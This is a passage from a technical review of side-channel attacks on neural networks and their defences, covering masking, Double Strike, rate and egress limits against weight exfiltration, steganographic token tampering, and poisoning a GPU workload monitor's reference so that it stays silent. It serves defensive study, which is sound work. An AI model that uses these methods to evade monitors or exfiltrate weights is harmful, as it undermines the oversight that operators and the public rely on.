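A defence also has to cover the connection to the user. Many companies build their own chatbot on another provider's model. The provider may pad or group its packets, but the company's server unpacks them and often sends the text on one token at a time, so the company needs to add these defences on its own server too. In Zhang, Wu and colleagues' tests, an eavesdropper could identify the topic of 92% of medical conversations with a chatbot built this way on GPT-4o, compared with 73% when listening to GPT-4o's API directly. Of the seven types of service they examined, only the chatbots that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google run themselves combined padding with grouping all the way to the user.

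## Which countermeasures in circuits and arithmetic hold up, and at what cost?

Padding a chatbot's packets does not stop an attacker with a probe on the chip or an antenna in the next room. Designers have to change the signal that the hardware gives off. They can block it with metal, obscure it with noise or by reordering operations, or keep it constant regardless of the data. They can also randomise the data so that the signal at any one moment does not depend on the secret. This method, called masking, has the strongest evidence behind it, but it adds a lot of overhead, and the main tests used small networks.

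### Shielding and jamming

Mohammadi and colleagues list metal enclosures, absorbing materials and filters that smooth the power supply. They say these are expensive but hardly slow the device down, and are common in military and industrial equipment. They give no measurements for a neural network.

Signal strength is inversely proportional to distance in the far field, so a shield that weakens the field tenfold also cuts the range of an attacker's antenna tenfold. By this rough estimate, it would reduce the range of ModelSpy, which reconstructed architectures from up to 6 metres away, to 60 cm. Gaps for cables and cooling air would make a real enclosure less effective. Shielding is also little use on a device the attacker owns, because the attacker can open the enclosure.

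According to AlphaGalileo's *AI Blueprints Stolen with a Single Antenna... Countermeasures Also Proposed*, ModelSpy's developers suggest defending with electromagnetic interference and "computational obfuscation", which presumably means adding or rearranging work to disguise the layers. The announcement gives no test results for either. In the developers' closest experiment to a test of interference, a busy WiFi access point noticeably reduced accuracy at 1 metre from the target but not at 2. A purpose-built jammer could be stronger, but the graphics card's signal covers a wide band, so an attacker might tune to another frequency.

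### Why noise only raises the number of traces

In correlation power analysis (CPA), even a wrong guess gets a score slightly above or below zero by chance. With *N* traces, these chance scores have a standard deviation of about 1/√*N*. Suppose the attacker wants the right guess, whose true correlation is *r*, to score at least four standard deviations above zero. Then

*r* ≥ 4/√*N*, so *N* ≥ 16/*r*²

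The attack requires 1,600 traces at a correlation of 0.1, 6,400 at 0.05 and 160,000 at 0.01. Halving the correlation quadruples the number of traces required but doesn't prevent the attack.

Noise is also an inefficient way to reduce the correlation. If the part of the signal that depends on the secret has variance *S* and the noise has variance *σ*², the best possible correlation is

*r* = 1/√(1 + *σ*²/*S*)

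To reduce *r* from 0.1 to 0.05, the designer must raise *σ*²/*S* from 99 to 399. With four times the noise, the attacker needs only four times as many traces. The device spends energy on that noise every time it runs, whereas the attacker collects the traces only once. *BarraCUDA* collected millions of traces in ten days.

Shuffling puts the multiplications in a new random order on each run. With 16 multiplications, the one the attacker targets occurs at any given moment in only one run out of 16. The correlation falls to a sixteenth, so the attacker needs 256 times as many traces. But if the attacker adds up the signal from all 16 moments, which always include the right one, the correlation falls only to about a quarter, and 16 times as many traces are enough.

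The random order must stay secret, so *Make Shuffling Great Again* (2025) proposes a side-channel-resistant version of Fisher-Yates, the standard algorithm for shuffling a list. Shuffling is also hard to apply to larger chips. Kurian, Dubey and colleagues (2025), in *No TPU Left Behind*, point out that it relies on a chip doing its multiplications one after another, while GPUs and Google's tensor processing units (TPUs) do many at once.

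### Constant time does not mean constant power

Designers can eliminate many timing leaks by writing constant-time code or by reading every weight for every token, though reading every weight gives up the time saved by skipping inactive neurons. Power draw still varies, and it can reveal weights even when timing doesn't. In *MaskedNet*, Dubey, Cammarota and Aysu (2019) built a network with a constant running time and no external memory on a reprogrammable chip, and recovered weights from about 45,000 traces of its power draw.

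Dual-rail logic is also meant to keep the power draw constant. Every signal gets a second wire that carries the opposite value, and both wires reset to zero before each step. One wire then switches on every time, whether the value is 0 or 1. The two wires must have almost exactly the same electrical load, which is difficult to achieve. *BoMaNet* (Dubey, Cammarota and Aysu, 2020) cites earlier work in which a local electromagnetic probe defeated a well-balanced dual-rail design.

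### Splitting a weight into two random shares

Masking splits a secret number into random parts called shares. Suppose a weight is 3 and the chip's numbers wrap around at 256, as 8-bit numbers do. Before each run, the chip picks a random number, say 200, and stores the weight as 200 and 59. These add up to 259, which wraps around to 3. If the input is 5, the chip multiplies each share separately:

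- 200 × 5 = 1,000, which wraps around to 232.
- 59 × 5 = 295, which wraps around to 39.

The results add up to 271, which wraps around to 15, the correct product of 3 and 5. The next run uses a different random number. Either share alone is equally likely to be any number from 0 to 255, so an attacker can't use a guess about the weight to predict the power draw at any single moment.

A linear layer consists only of multiplications and additions, so the chip can run it once for each share and add the results at the end, which roughly doubles the work. An activation function such as ReLU is harder to compute on shares. Suppose a neuron's total is −2, stored as 5 and −7. ReLU should return 0, but applying it to each share gives 5 and 0, which add up to 5. The chip can't add the shares first, because that would put the total back on a wire. It needs a circuit that works out the sign of the total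 from the separate shares.

MaskedNet recognises handwritten digits using weights that are all either 1 or −1. Dubey and colleagues split each input into two shares, which randomises the sums just as splitting the weights would. The chip uses the same adders for both shares, one after the other. The activation function, which returns only the sign of the total, needs a chain of 19 lookup tables that each use a fresh random bit. These tables, and others that convert between two kinds of shares, account for most of the extra logic.

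The textbook method also leaks information in a neural network, because numbers there normally don't wrap around. When a random number from 0 to 255 is subtracted from a pixel's value, the result is positive about 75% of the time if the value is above 128, but only about 25% of the time if it is below. The sign therefore reveals something about the pixel. Dubey and colleagues protected the sign with dual-rail logic but could still distinguish its two values after 40,000 traces.

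### What masking costs and what it stops

BoMaNet masks every operation and uses a different kind of share, which combine through exclusive-or (XOR), an operation on two bits that gives 1 if they differ. This reverses the costs. Masking the sign function requires only one inverter, but integer addition becomes expensive because its carries depend on AND operations. If *a* = *a*<sub>0</sub> ⊕ *a*<sub>1</sub> and *b* = *b*<sub>0</sub> ⊕ *b*<sub>1</sub>, where ⊕ means XOR, then

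*a* AND *b* = *a*<sub>0</sub>*b*<sub>0</sub> ⊕ *a*<sub>0</sub>*b*<sub>1</sub> ⊕ *a*<sub>1</sub>*b*<sub>0</sub> ⊕ *a*<sub>1</sub>*b*<sub>1</sub>

The first two terms together equal *a*<sub>0</sub>*b*, which contains the unmasked secret *b*, so the circuit must mix in a random bit before combining them. If that bit arrives late, the secret briefly appears on a wire. Dubey and colleagues added registers to make the signals arrive together. The adder grew from 10 lookup tables to 954 lookup tables and 1,050 registers.

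| | MaskedNet | BoMaNet |
|---|---|---|
| Lookup tables | 20,296 → 55,508 (2.7 times) | 1,833 → 9,833 (5.4 times) |
| Single-bit registers | 18,733 → 33,290 (1.8 times) | 1,125 → 7,624 (6.8 times) |
| Clock cycles per image | 3,192 → 7,248 (2.3 times) | 2.85 million → 2.94 million (about 3% more) |

BoMaNet's running time hardly increased because its adder works on 101 neurons in rotation while it waits for each result. Storing those unfinished sums takes up most of the extra area.

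Dubey and colleagues calculate that the area-time product of BoMaNet, which is fully masked, is roughly 100 times that of MaskedNet, which is partially masked, and they attribute the difference to full masking. But the two designs already differed by a factor of about 68 before masking, because BoMaNet does its additions one at a time. Masking multiplied the area-time product by about 6.1 in BoMaNet and 5.2 in MaskedNet, so full masking added only slightly more overhead than partial masking. Dubey and colleagues did not measure energy. Mohammadi and colleagues describe masking's power overhead as moderate but give no figure.

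An attack on MaskedNet succeeded after 200 traces with its random numbers turned off, but still failed after 100,000 with them on. The evidence is weaker for the sums, because attacking them took about 45,000 traces even in the original unprotected design. BoMaNet passed leakage assessment with 2 million traces, except at the start of the run, where the test detected the input. Collecting those traces took a week.

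A second-order attack can get around two-share masking by combining information about both shares, for example by squaring the variations in the signal. Such an attack succeeded against MaskedNet's activation function after about 3,700 traces. BoMaNet showed no second-order leak in 1 million traces, but 32 copies of its basic masked gate, tested separately, leaked within 500,000.

MaskedNet's 3,700 traces came from a board with very little noise, and noise makes masking much more effective. A second-order attack combines two noisy values, so its correlation is roughly the product of two correlations. If noise halves each correlation, their product falls to a quarter, and the attacker needs 16 times as many traces, compared with four times as many for an attack that uses one value. Designers can also use more shares, but the overhead grows roughly with the square of the number of shares.

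Masking can fail for physical reasons even when the arithmetic is sound. *Make Shuffling Great Again* cites a 2024 paper on heat-induced power leakage in masked networks.

### Double Strike and the cost of protecting only some weights

In 2025, Ding and colleagues proposed MACPruning, a defence with lower overhead. It adapts pruning, which speeds up a network by skipping calculations that have little effect on accuracy. The device stores a map of the important pixels. The network's first layer always processes those pixels and randomly skips some of the others on each run.

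Skipping shifts the timing of later multiplications, so the traces no longer line up. It also changes the running total in a way the attacker cannot predict. In theory, the number of traces the attacker needs grows exponentially.

Casalino, Méndez Real and colleagues (2026), in *Double Strike*, found a way around this. The program follows one path for an important pixel, another for a less important pixel that it processes, and a third for a pixel that it skips. Each path leaves a section of the trace with its own length and shape. The researchers exploited this in four steps:

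1. They identified the three shapes, using their knowledge of the code and the processor.
2. They slid the shapes along each trace to label every multiplication.
3. They set the skipped pixels to zero in their record of the input, so that they could predict the running total.
4. They cut out the sections for important weights and joined them together, which lined up the traces again.

The researchers then ran ordinary correlation power analysis (CPA). Their target was a small network on a Cortex-M4 microcontroller, with five neurons in its first layer. They attacked seven weights in each neuron, 35 in total, of which 25 were important and 10 less important. With up to 50,000 traces, CPA alone recovered 3 of the 25 important weights, and their method recovered 24. The attack also failed to recover the remaining important weight from an unprotected version of the network.

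The attack also recovered all ten of the less important weights. The processor apparently still leaks information about one weight while it handles the next, so a trace section for an important weight can expose the weight before it. Each extra skippable weight between the two would double the number of traces needed.

These results depend on Casalino and colleagues' assumption that, for each weight, the attacker already knew all the earlier ones, which makes the attack easier. They also wrote their own version of MACPruning because Ding and colleagues had not released theirs, and they chose the important pixels at random.

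Removing the revealing branches from MACPruning's code would not solve the underlying problem, which is that the defence never skips an important weight. The weights that matter most for accuracy therefore get the least protection, and any weight that the device uses on every run is probably important. If the device skips the others half the time, an unimportant weight has a one-in-a-million chance of being used in all of 20 runs. An attacker who can tell a skipped multiplication from a real one can therefore identify the important weights from a few dozen clean traces. Casalino and colleagues argue that this attack would work on a version without the revealing branches, but they did not test it.

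### Training several versions of each layer

The Kurian team's defence needs no new hardware. They train several interchangeable versions of each layer, and the device picks one version of each layer at random for every run. An extra term in the training objective makes the versions' weights differ as much as possible without reducing accuracy.

This was tested on a Google Edge TPU, a commercial chip for small devices. The chip can't follow an "if" instruction, so it multiplies the chosen version by 1 and the others by 0, then adds the results.

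Kurian and colleagues measured the remaining leakage with a *t*-test, which compares traces from a fixed input with traces from random inputs:

*t* = (*μ<sub>f</sub>* − *μ<sub>r</sub>*) / √(*σ<sub>f</sub>*²/*N<sub>f</sub>* + *σ<sub>r</sub>*²/*N<sub>r</sub>*)

Here *μ* is the average signal, *σ*² is its variance and *N* is the number of traces, for the fixed (*f*) and random (*r*) inputs. A score above 4.5 counts as a leak. Switching versions increases the variance but leaves the difference between the averages unchanged, so, like noise, it makes the signal harder to detect without removing it.

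| Protected layer | Reduction in *t* | Traces needed to restore the original score |
|---|---|---|
| Digit recogniser, first layer | 155 → 152 | 1.04 times as many |
| Digit recogniser, second layer | 312 → 101 | 9.5 times as many |
| EfficientNet, first layer | 71.4% | 12 times as many |
| EfficientNet, second layer | 48.8% | 4 times as many |

The last column follows from the formula, because *t* grows with the square root of the number of traces. Protecting these two layers of EfficientNet, an image-recognition network, increased the time per image from 19.5 ms to 62 ms, a factor of 3.2. Accuracy fell by 0.3 percentage points, and training took 2.7 times as long.

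Kurian and colleagues' best result used eight versions with a much stronger push to keep them apart. Most of the digit recogniser's second layer scored below 4.5, although its peak was slightly above. But this test used only 20,000 traces, while the earlier ones used 100,000. With 100,000, a score of 4.5 would rise to about 10. The first layer scored 42 even with 20,000 traces.

They also say that security improves quadratically while overhead grows linearly with the number of versions. Their formula doesn't support a quadratic improvement from adding versions. If the distance between versions stays the same, going from two versions to eight reduces *t* by at most about a quarter. The improvement comes mainly from making the versions more different. They did not try to recover any weights, so the number of traces a real attack would need remains unclear.

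### Hiding the pattern of memory traffic

Even when memory is encrypted, its traffic reveals where layers begin and how large they are. Some designs add dummy reads and writes to disguise this. Shrivastava and Sarangi (2024), in *NeuroPlug*, describe the observed traffic as *X* + *N*, where *X* is the real amount and *N* is the added noise. An attacker can average many runs to find *X* plus the average noise. If the designers built that average into the chip, an insider could leak it, and the attacker could subtract it to find *X*.

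Other dummy traffic is easier to spot. In one design, the next layer never read the 784 dummy writes, so an attacker could discard them and keep the 1,568 real ones. Shrivastava and Sarangi say they broke six earlier defences with at most 60,000 runs each, which they estimate would take eight to ten hours on a real chip.

NeuroPlug compresses the data before writing it to memory. The attacker sees *CX* + *N*, where *X* is the real amount of data, *N* is the noise, and *C* depends on how well the data compress. If the attacker observes 6,000 blocks and knows that 1,000 are noise, the other 5,000 could be 10,000 blocks compressed to 50% of their size, or 6,250 compressed to 80%. NeuroPlug also divides the data into tiles and packs these into bins, so that the boundaries between transfers don't match the boundaries between layers.

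Shrivastava and Sarangi calculate that compression increases the number of possible architectures by a factor of about 10<sup>70</sup>, and report 15% better performance than DNNCloak, the closest earlier design. The first figure is a poor measure of protection against an attacker who can rule out many candidates at once. *C* is also easier to estimate in the first few layers if the attacker knows the input, so NeuroPlug adds random data there. NeuroPlug does not protect against power or electromagnetic attacks, which the researchers exclude.

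### Which defences run on data-centre GPUs?

None of these tests of masking, random skipping or multiple layer versions used a data-centre GPU. MaskedNet and BoMaNet ran on reprogrammable chips at 24 MHz, the MACPruning test used a microcontroller, and Kurian and colleagues used an Edge TPU. Shrivastava and Sarangi had no manufactured chip to test NeuroPlug on.

Masking is particularly hard to transfer to GPUs. Kurian and colleagues note that it requires changes to the arithmetic circuits, which a customer can't make to a finished GPU. A GPU could still process two shares of a linear layer as two ordinary matrix multiplications, but large models often use floating-point numbers, which do not wrap around. A large random mask would also destroy small values. In the common 16-bit format, neighbouring numbers around 1,000 are 0.5 apart, so adding 1,000 to a weight of 0.1 gives exactly 1,000.

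Training several versions of a layer would be easier to adapt because it needs no special circuits. A GPU can also select a version directly instead of multiplying the unused ones by zero, which could reduce the delay. But storing even two versions of every layer would double the memory a large language model needs for its weights.

A dense model that skips no weights accesses them in a fixed pattern on a data-centre GPU, but neither this pattern nor the GPU's confidential mode changes what the chip emits. An operator worried about probes and antennas therefore has to keep them away from the machine.

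## What do access limits and monitoring add?

An operator cannot stop a GPU from giving off signals, but can often decide who gets close enough to measure them. Most attacks require a particular kind of access, such as a probe beside the chip, a program on the same processor or an account that can submit any input. Access limits deny attackers that access. Monitoring can detect those who get it anyway, but only if the attack leaves something to record.

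### Taking away the attacker's position

| Control | What it blocks | What it leaves |
|---|---|---|
| One customer per machine | Cache timing, shared GPU drivers and Rowhammer from a neighbour | Leaks between users of the same service; the machine's operator |
| Performance counters for administrators only | Attacks that read the counters to see which experts ran | Attacks that time their own memory reads |
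| A guarded zone around the hardware | Probes and memory interposers | Antennas outside the zone |
| Few people with access to the weights | Direct copying by most staff and by intruders with their passwords | The people who still have access |
| Limits on who may choose exact inputs | Attacks that set some inputs to zero or search for a threshold | Attacks that need only known inputs |

Giving each customer a whole machine is simple but often expensive. A customer who needs a machine for six hours a day has to pay for all 24, which is four times the cost of the hours used.

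Restricting inputs is a less burdensome defence against attacks that need particular input values. The attack on 8-bit weights in *BarraCUDA*, for example, relied on setting most inputs to zero. A service can accept raw numerical inputs only from customers it trusts and rescale everyone else's.

A guarded zone has to be larger than the server room, because ModelSpy's antenna worked through walls and from several metres away. Redwood Research's *Preventing model exfiltration with upload limits* outlines a more secure building, with thick walls, a metal cage that blocks radio signals and a single entrance where guards search everyone who leaves. Small devices inside the zone are also a risk. *Exploiting HDMI and USB Ports for GPU Side-Channel Insights* (2024) describes one that plugs into an ordinary port and infers GPU activity, including neural-network computations, from the power available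 there. It triggers no security alert because it doesn't use the data lines.

Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) describes how the company limits access to its model weights. An employee who needs access must use a physical security key, give a reason and get a second person's approval, and the permission soon expires. The company did not design these protections to stop state attackers who target it specifically, or insiders who already have access to systems that process the weights.

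Anthropic also requires partners that host its models to apply equivalent controls, but it can't enforce them as directly as its own. A critical post, *Anthropic is (probably) not meeting its RSP security commitments*, points out that the company promised to withstand corporate espionage teams, which would include those at the large cloud providers Google, Microsoft and Amazon.

Access controls can also fail without anyone noticing. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, a few contractors exploited a flaw to get an access key and used Anthropic's models outside their assigned work. The route stayed open for several weeks, until an outsider reported it in April 2026. Anthropic then contained the most serious part within 90 minutes, and nobody took any model weights.

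### How much time does a rate limit buy?

Correlation power analysis (CPA) needs many runs of the network, so an operator can slow the attack by limiting how often anyone may run the network. If the attack needs *N* traces and the limit is *q* runs per second, measurement takes at least *N*/*q* seconds.

An attacker who needs 15 million traces, roughly the scale of *BarraCUDA*'s longest measurement, must run the network about 17 times a second to finish in ten days.

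| Traces needed | At 17 runs per second | At one run per second |
|---|---|---|
| 15 million | 10 days | 174 days |
| 300,000 | 4.8 hours | 3.5 days |
| 10,000 | 10 minutes | 2.8 hours |

The second row is the average for one 8-bit weight in *BarraCUDA*, and the third is *Kraken*'s best result for a single weight. A limit that looks sufficient against one attack therefore gives little protection against the next. To make the 10,000-trace attack last 174 days, the operator would have to limit runs to one every 25 minutes.

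The limit also has to count model runs rather than requests, because a language model runs once for each token it generates. A customer who sends one request a second and gets 500-token answers causes about 500 runs a second. At that rate, 15 million runs take just over eight hours.

Someone who owns the device can avoid such a limit by disconnecting the device and running it as they like. Building the limit into the hardware would not help much, because a camera that analyses 30 pictures a second completes 15 million runs in less than six days of normal use. A limit also doesn't affect a listener with an antenna, who sends no requests and records the runs that other people cause.

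### Limiting the data that leaves

An intruder on the server doesn't need traces, because they can read the weights directly. But they still have to get the weights out, and a large model is a very large file. *Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits* (2026) explains that this size helps the defender, because if only 10 GB leaves a data centre, nobody can steal more than 10 GB through its network, whatever the attack.

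The time needed to send a model out is

*T* = *M*/(*cBf*)

where *M* is the model's size, *c* is how many times smaller the intruder can make it, *B* is the daily limit on outgoing data and *f* is the share of that data the intruder can use. Consider a model with 500 billion weights of 16 bits each, which is 1 TB, and a limit of 10 GB a day. An intruder who could use the entire limit would need 100 days.

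Compression considerably shortens the time needed to steal a model's weights. Brown, Rivera and colleagues (2026), in *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft*, point out that a thief can accept a damaged copy and repair it later with more training, whereas a company needs a compressed model that works immediately. They compressed a small model, Qwen2-1.5B, to 1.15 bits per weight and then retrained it on about 0.01% as much text as its original training used. Its score on MMLU, a general-knowledge test, fell only from 56.5% to 54.9%.

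Brown and colleagues call this 16-fold compression, though 16 bits divided by 1.15 is closer to 14. The copy was also worse at predicting ordinary text than its test score suggests. A 7-billion-weight model did much worse at 1.52 bits per weight, with its score falling from 70.5% to 48.5%, but the researchers retrained it far less. They expect larger models to compress better.

| What the intruder can do | Time to send the 1 TB model |
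|---|---|
| Use the whole limit, without compression | 100 days |
| Use the whole limit, at 1.15 bits per weight | 7 days |
| Use a tenth of the limit, at 1.15 bits per weight | 72 days |
| Use 0.5% of the limit, at 1.15 bits per weight | About 4 years |

A limit of 10 GB a day is realistic only for a small service. Brown and colleagues assume that a typical user receives ten pages of text a day, or about 30 kB, so 10 GB would serve about 330,000 people. A service with 100 million daily users would send 3 TB a day, enough for three uncompressed copies of the model. Popular services therefore have to shrink or check their legitimate traffic.

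A Redwood Research post proposes shrinking this output with the help of a weaker model whose theft the company could tolerate. The strong model stays in an inner data centre, and copies of the weak one run both there and outside. The inner centre sends only the parts of each answer that the weak model fails to predict, and the outer copy fills in the rest. If this made answers 100 times smaller, the 3 TB would become 30 GB. The author, who is not a security expert, calls that figure optimistic and gives the approach a 25% chance of cheaply preventing theft over the network, and a 60% chance of being useful even without a strong guarantee.

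The defence in the last row of the table checks the model's answers for signs of tampering. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues, 2025) describes how this works when an intruder hides data in an answer by changing some of its tokens. A language model chooses each token using a pseudorandom number, which a trusted second server can reproduce. Suppose the model gives "cat" a probability of 50%, "dog" 30% and "bird" 20%, and the number is 0.62. When the probabilities are added in that order, "dog" covers the range from 0.5 to 0.8, so the server should return "dog". Rounding differences might explain a different word if the number were 0.5001, but not at 0.62, so the intruder can safely change a token only when the number is very close to the boundary between two words.

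In tests on Qwen3-30B-A3B, this left less than 0.5% of the traffic available for hidden data. At about 1 TB of traffic a day, stealing a 1 TB model would take more than 200 days instead of one. The false alarm rate is less clear, because Rinberg and colleagues give it as 10<sup>−2</sup> in their abstract and 10<sup>−2</sup>% later in the paper. A million checks would produce 10,000 false alarms at the first rate and 100 at the second.

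Enforcing the limit is straightforward. *SNAS* (2026), a design for isolating customers' programs on the cloud platform Snowflake, gives every outgoing packet an earliest departure time based on its size and the permitted rate. At 10 GB a day, or 116 kB a second, a 1,500-byte packet would delay the next one by 13 milliseconds. An intruder who takes over the machine enforcing the limit could remove the limit, so Redwood Research suggests putting several independent monitors on the outgoing cable.

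By May 2025, Anthropic had introduced what it called preliminary limits on outbound data. It expected to lower them until even an intruder who had compromised much of the system would find it very difficult to remove a model before being detected. It also reported that setting the limits had an immediate benefit because it had to find out what data was leaving and why.

These limits protect weights much better than they protect users, because a private conversation may take up only a few kilobytes. A description of the model's architecture may be just as small. The limits also don't stop a probe, which sends its recordings to the attacker's own equipment, or an intruder who leaves the weights in place and runs the model there.

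### What monitoring can notice

Processor performance counters can reveal cache attacks. A Prime+Probe attack, for example, causes many cache misses in both the attacker's program and the victim's. An operator can read the counters at short intervals and raise an alarm when misses become unusually frequent. However, ordinary programs that process large amounts of data, such as neural networks, also cause cache misses and can trigger false alarms.

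Even a very accurate detector can raise too many false alarms. If it checks a machine 100 times a second and is wrong once in every 10,000 checks, it raises 864 false alarms a day. Another approach compares a GPU's side-channel signals with those from a known good run. *ShadowScope* (2025), which proposes a new version of this approach, describes existing versions as fragile, easily disturbed by other activity and hard to extend to varied workloads.

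Operators can also look for suspicious requests. *A Systematic Survey of Model Extraction Attacks and Defenses* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2025) lists this among the protections available to a hosted service, along with adding small errors to the outputs and limiting access. Some attacks produce a recognisable pattern of requests. The threshold search against SGX enclaves changes one input and keeps the rest fixed as it narrows in on a single value, and attacks on shared caches send many requests with the same opening but different endings.

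Copying a model's abilities through its answers is harder to spot, because each request can look normal. The campaign that Anthropic attributed to three rival laboratories spread 16 million exchanges over 24,000 accounts, an average of about 670 each. Checking accounts one at a time could easily miss such a campaign, so the operator has to find what the accounts have in common.

GPUs also report their own power use, temperature and activity. *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* (Rahman and Tajdari, 2026) used these readings to distinguish training from other work on nine GPU models with 98.2% accuracy. In harder tests, accuracy fell to between 43% and 87%. The readings come from software on the machine, so anyone who controls it may be able to falsify them.

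None of these methods detects a passive radio listener. An antenna sends no requests, runs no program and adds no load, so it leaves nothing to log. The only evidence would be the equipment itself, if a guard found it.

### Using supply current to check a GPU

Power measurements can also help the defender. Governments that agree to restrict AI training would need a way to check what a company's GPUs are doing. *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (Kimpson, 2026) tested whether an inspector could do this with a current probe that the company does not control.

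In this threat model, the company states what work a GPU does and controls all the software on it, but cannot touch the probe. The inspector has recordings of the permitted work, called the reference, and looks for anything that differs from them. The inspector needs no examples of forbidden training and does not have to predict how the company might disguise it.

Kimpson clamped a probe around the extra power cable of one Nvidia H200 NVL and recorded 23.4 hours of current in 62 runs. All the AI workloads used one small language model with 168 million weights. The permitted work was prefill, decode and idling. The forbidden work was training, sometimes disguised in one of five ways:

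- taking turns with permitted work;
- running at the same time as permitted work, as a separate program;
- varying the time between training steps;
- padding the training;
- lowering the GPU's power limit.

The detector converts each five-second window of current into 25 numbers that describe its frequencies and rhythm. It then scores each window with an isolation forest, which repeatedly splits the data at random. Unusual windows end up alone after fewer splits, so they score higher. The threshold is the 95th percentile of window scores from a separate set of permitted recordings. The monitor raises an alarm when at least three of five consecutive windows score above this threshold.

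The detector flagged at least 99.9% of training windows for every type of disguise. On a separate day of testing, the monitor caught all 188 scored episodes of training that alternated with decode. Kimpson counted 47 of these as detected because an alarm was already on when they began, so the test has fewer than 188 independent successes. Half the new alarms came within 3.0 seconds.

The monitor raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of permitted work, but the GPU was idle for 8.35 of those hours. It raised none during decode, but decode lasted less than half an hour, so Kimpson estimates that the true rate during decode could be as high as 6.3 an hour. Even one false alarm every 8.8 hours would mean more than 1,100 an hour across 10,000 GPUs.

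The signal from decode stayed fairly stable. Across five runs on four days, the detector flagged 5 of 850 windows, the first window of each run. This low rate depended on a reference recorded over several days. When Kimpson used four minutes of a single run as the reference instead, a simpler check flagged 29% of decode windows from other days.

An alarm shows only that the GPU did something undeclared. The monitor was in alarm 99.8% of the time during heavy non-AI work. Such alarms could help an operator find an intruder's program, but Kimpson did not test the monitor on the light, intermittent activity of a program that spies on neighbouring programs.

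### When the reference is incomplete

The check is only as good as its reference, which has two parts. One is used to train the detector to recognise permitted work, and the other to set the threshold. A mistake can have opposite effects depending on which part it is in.

| Reference | Hidden training on the test day | Effect on permitted work |
|---|---|---|
| Complete | All 188 episodes detected | One false alarm, while idle |
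| Idling missing from both parts | An alarm was already on when 164 of the 188 episodes began | In alarm for 99.97% of idle time |
| Idling missing from the first part but present in the second | All 188 episodes missed | No alarms |

In the second row, the alarm hardly ever stops, so the inspector can see that something is wrong. The failure in the third row is much more dangerous because the monitor raises no alarm, whatever the GPU does. The detector was not trained on idle GPUs, so it gives idling a high score. These scores also help set the threshold, raising it from 0.629 to 0.786, above the scores of hidden training.

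An inspector can expose this fault by running known training. The working monitor flagged all of it, and the silent one flagged 0.17%. But a dishonest company could cause a subtler fault by training while the inspector records the reference. The threshold ignores the top 5% of scores, so training only has to make up about 5% of the recording to raise it. Kimpson added 18 windows of training to 340 windows of permitted work, or 90 seconds in about half an hour. The monitor then missed all of the training run that most resembled permitted work but still flagged more than 99% of ordinary training, so a test with ordinary training would not have revealed the problem.

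Inspectors therefore have to make sure that no training takes place while they record. They also need to test the monitor with training disguised as closely as possible as permitted work. A company that serves many models would have to declare every one, and Kimpson did not test how the size of the reference grows with the number of models. The disguises Kimpson tested also did not adapt to the detector, whereas a determined company's would.

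The recordings also need protection, because they are side-channel traces of the company's own machines. The probe took about 200,000 samples a second, far too few to isolate a single multiplication. But prefill and decode were easy to tell apart in the current, so someone who stole the recordings could learn when the service was busy and perhaps how long its prompts and answers were.

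## If part of a model leaks, how can it be used, and how should defenders test?

An operator may never learn that a model's architecture has leaked, because eavesdropping with an antenna leaves no trace in the system's logs. An attacker cannot run the model from its architecture alone, but can build a similar network to practise attacks on and learn some of the missing details through ordinary queries to the service. Defenders should therefore test a system as if the attacker already knew its design. They also need separate tests for timing, traffic and emissions, because none of these appear in the model's answers.

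### Practising on a surrogate

A surrogate model is the attacker's own approximation of the target. The attacker knows the surrogate's weights, so they can calculate how each number in an input affects the output. This makes it easy to find an adversarial example, an input with small changes that cause a wrong answer. The attacker then submits this example to the target. If the two networks are similar enough, the example often transfers, meaning it fools the target too.

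A simple way to alter an image is the fast gradient sign method:

*x*′ = *x* + *ε* × sign(∂*L*/∂*x*)

Here *x* is the list of pixel values and *L* measures how wrong the surrogate's answer is. The method works out whether raising each value would increase or reduce *L*, then moves every value by the same small amount, *ε*, in the direction that increases *L*.

Suppose a surrogate recognises a stop sign when 2*a* − 3*b* + *c* is above zero, and the attacker can change each input by at most *ε* = 0.03. Lowering *a*, raising *b* and lowering *c* by that amount reduces the surrogate's score by 0.03 × (2 + 3 + 1) = 0.18. If the real network uses 1.8*a* − 2.5*b* − 0.5*c*, the same changes reduce its score by 0.03 × (1.8 + 2.5 − 0.5) = 0.114. The largest possible reduction is 0.144, so the attacker gets most of the effect despite moving *c* the wrong way. Even a colour image of 32 × 32 pixels has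 3,072 values, so many tiny changes can add up to a large change in the score.

Xiao and colleagues used this method to test whether the architectures that ModelSpy reconstructs from radio emissions are good enough for such an attack. They attacked five image-recognition networks with surrogates of various designs, using 10,000 test images from each of two datasets. The table gives the share of attacks that succeeded. Its second column averages the results for the four surrogate designs that differ from the target, to show what an attacker who guessed the architecture wrongly could expect.

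| Target | Wrong design | Ensemble of designs | ModelSpy's reconstruction | Exact architecture |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet, CIFAR-10 | 11% | 17% | 44% | 47% |
| VGG, CIFAR-10 | 27% | 31% | 49% | 49% |
| ResNet-34, CIFAR-10 | 36% | 42% | 64% | 68% |
| ResNet-101, CIFAR-10 | 37% | 41% | 56% | 58% |
| Vision Transformer, CIFAR-10 | 16% | 24% | 59% | 59% |
| Average of all five, CIFAR-10 | 25% | 31% | 54% | 56% |
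| Average of all five, CIFAR-100 | 35% | 39% | 59% | 60% |

Despite ModelSpy's reconstruction errors, its surrogates did almost as well as exact copies of the design. Xiao and colleagues report average gains over the ensemble of 22.8 and 19.8 percentage points on the two datasets. The gains over a single wrong design are larger, at about 29 and 25 points.

Much of the benefit comes from knowing the general type of network. Adversarial inputs made with a ResNet-101 surrogate fooled ResNet-34 60% of the time, compared with 64% for ModelSpy's reconstruction. An attacker who correctly guesses that a company uses a ResNet therefore gains little from capturing the leak with an antenna. The leak helps most when the target is unlike the attacker's other candidates, as AlexNet and the Vision Transformer were in these tests.

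These attacks altered digital images, so they do not show that a sticker on a road sign would fool a car, a scenario described by Xiao and colleagues. They also suggest, but did not test, that a better surrogate would help an attacker find out whether a particular patient's record was in the training data.

### Filling the gaps with queries

An attacker who has the architecture still needs weights. Attackers usually get a working set by sending inputs to the service and training a surrogate model on the answers. Zhao and colleagues note that attackers can use earlier answers to choose more informative queries, and so need fewer of them.

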